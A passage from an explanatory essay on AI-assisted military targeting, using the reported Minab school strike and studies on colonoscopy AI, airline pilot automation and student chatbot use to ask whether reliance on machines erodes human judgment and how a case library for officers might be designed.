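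These accounts may change when the findings appear, and they don't make clear what part the software played. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. That could be true even if a human made the final decision, as David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed.

If the reports are accurate, seven years before the strike an analyst had recorded that the target in Minab was a school, but the people choosing targets at Central Command did not see the entry. They already knew that they must not bomb a school, so they did not need a precedent for that. Minab is therefore weak evidence about whether cases can preserve moral judgment, and stronger evidence that a correct record can go unseen by the people who need it. A library of judged strikes could fail in the same way if it were kept in a separate system, or if each person assumed that somebody else, or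 some program, had checked it.

Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI could speed up that kind of error if it only copies what staff already do. In his view, whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. That checking has gone slowly at Minab, and officials told The Intercept that the Center, whose job was to learn from such events, could not investigate the strike. Until somebody publishes what the targeting staff saw and why they approved the strike, an editor could record the deaths but not write the part of the entry that would help the next officer.

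### Does judgment fade when machines take over?

Staff who relied on software to catch an old entry may still have been able to check for themselves. To test Vallor's prediction of moral deskilling, researchers would have to measure soldiers' unaided judgment before and after a machine took over some of the decisions. There seems to be no such study of judgments about force, so the best evidence comes from other work.

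The most direct measurement is from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

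The doctors missed growths in about six more patients out of every hundred, though each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the difference. It also measured only whether doctors noticed growths, and noticing is only part of judgment. It is the most important part here, because an officer watching a drone's video feed has to spot a child in the yard before any question of proportionality arises.

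Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a 2014 study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automatic systems in stages. The pilots were a little out of practice at flying by hand, but they could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds wandered while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks. The sample was small, and without earlier tests of the same pilots, the researchers could not show how much skill anyone had lost. Even so, the pattern should worry an army that keeps its officers on the loop as supervisors, because a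 supervisor's job is almost entirely thinking tasks.

Both studies deal with people who had already learned their trade. A recruit who uses the machine from the start may never learn those skills. The nearest evidence on learners comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot, many of whom asked it for the answers, did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for the exam, those students did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it.

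Another group used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld the answers. They did 127 per cent better than the unaided students in practice and about as well as them in the exam. A case library for lieutenants could follow either design. It could show an officer the verdict on the most similar past strike as soon as he describes his own, or show him only its facts, have him commit to a decision and a reason, and then reveal what earlier officers decided. No army seems to have compared the two.
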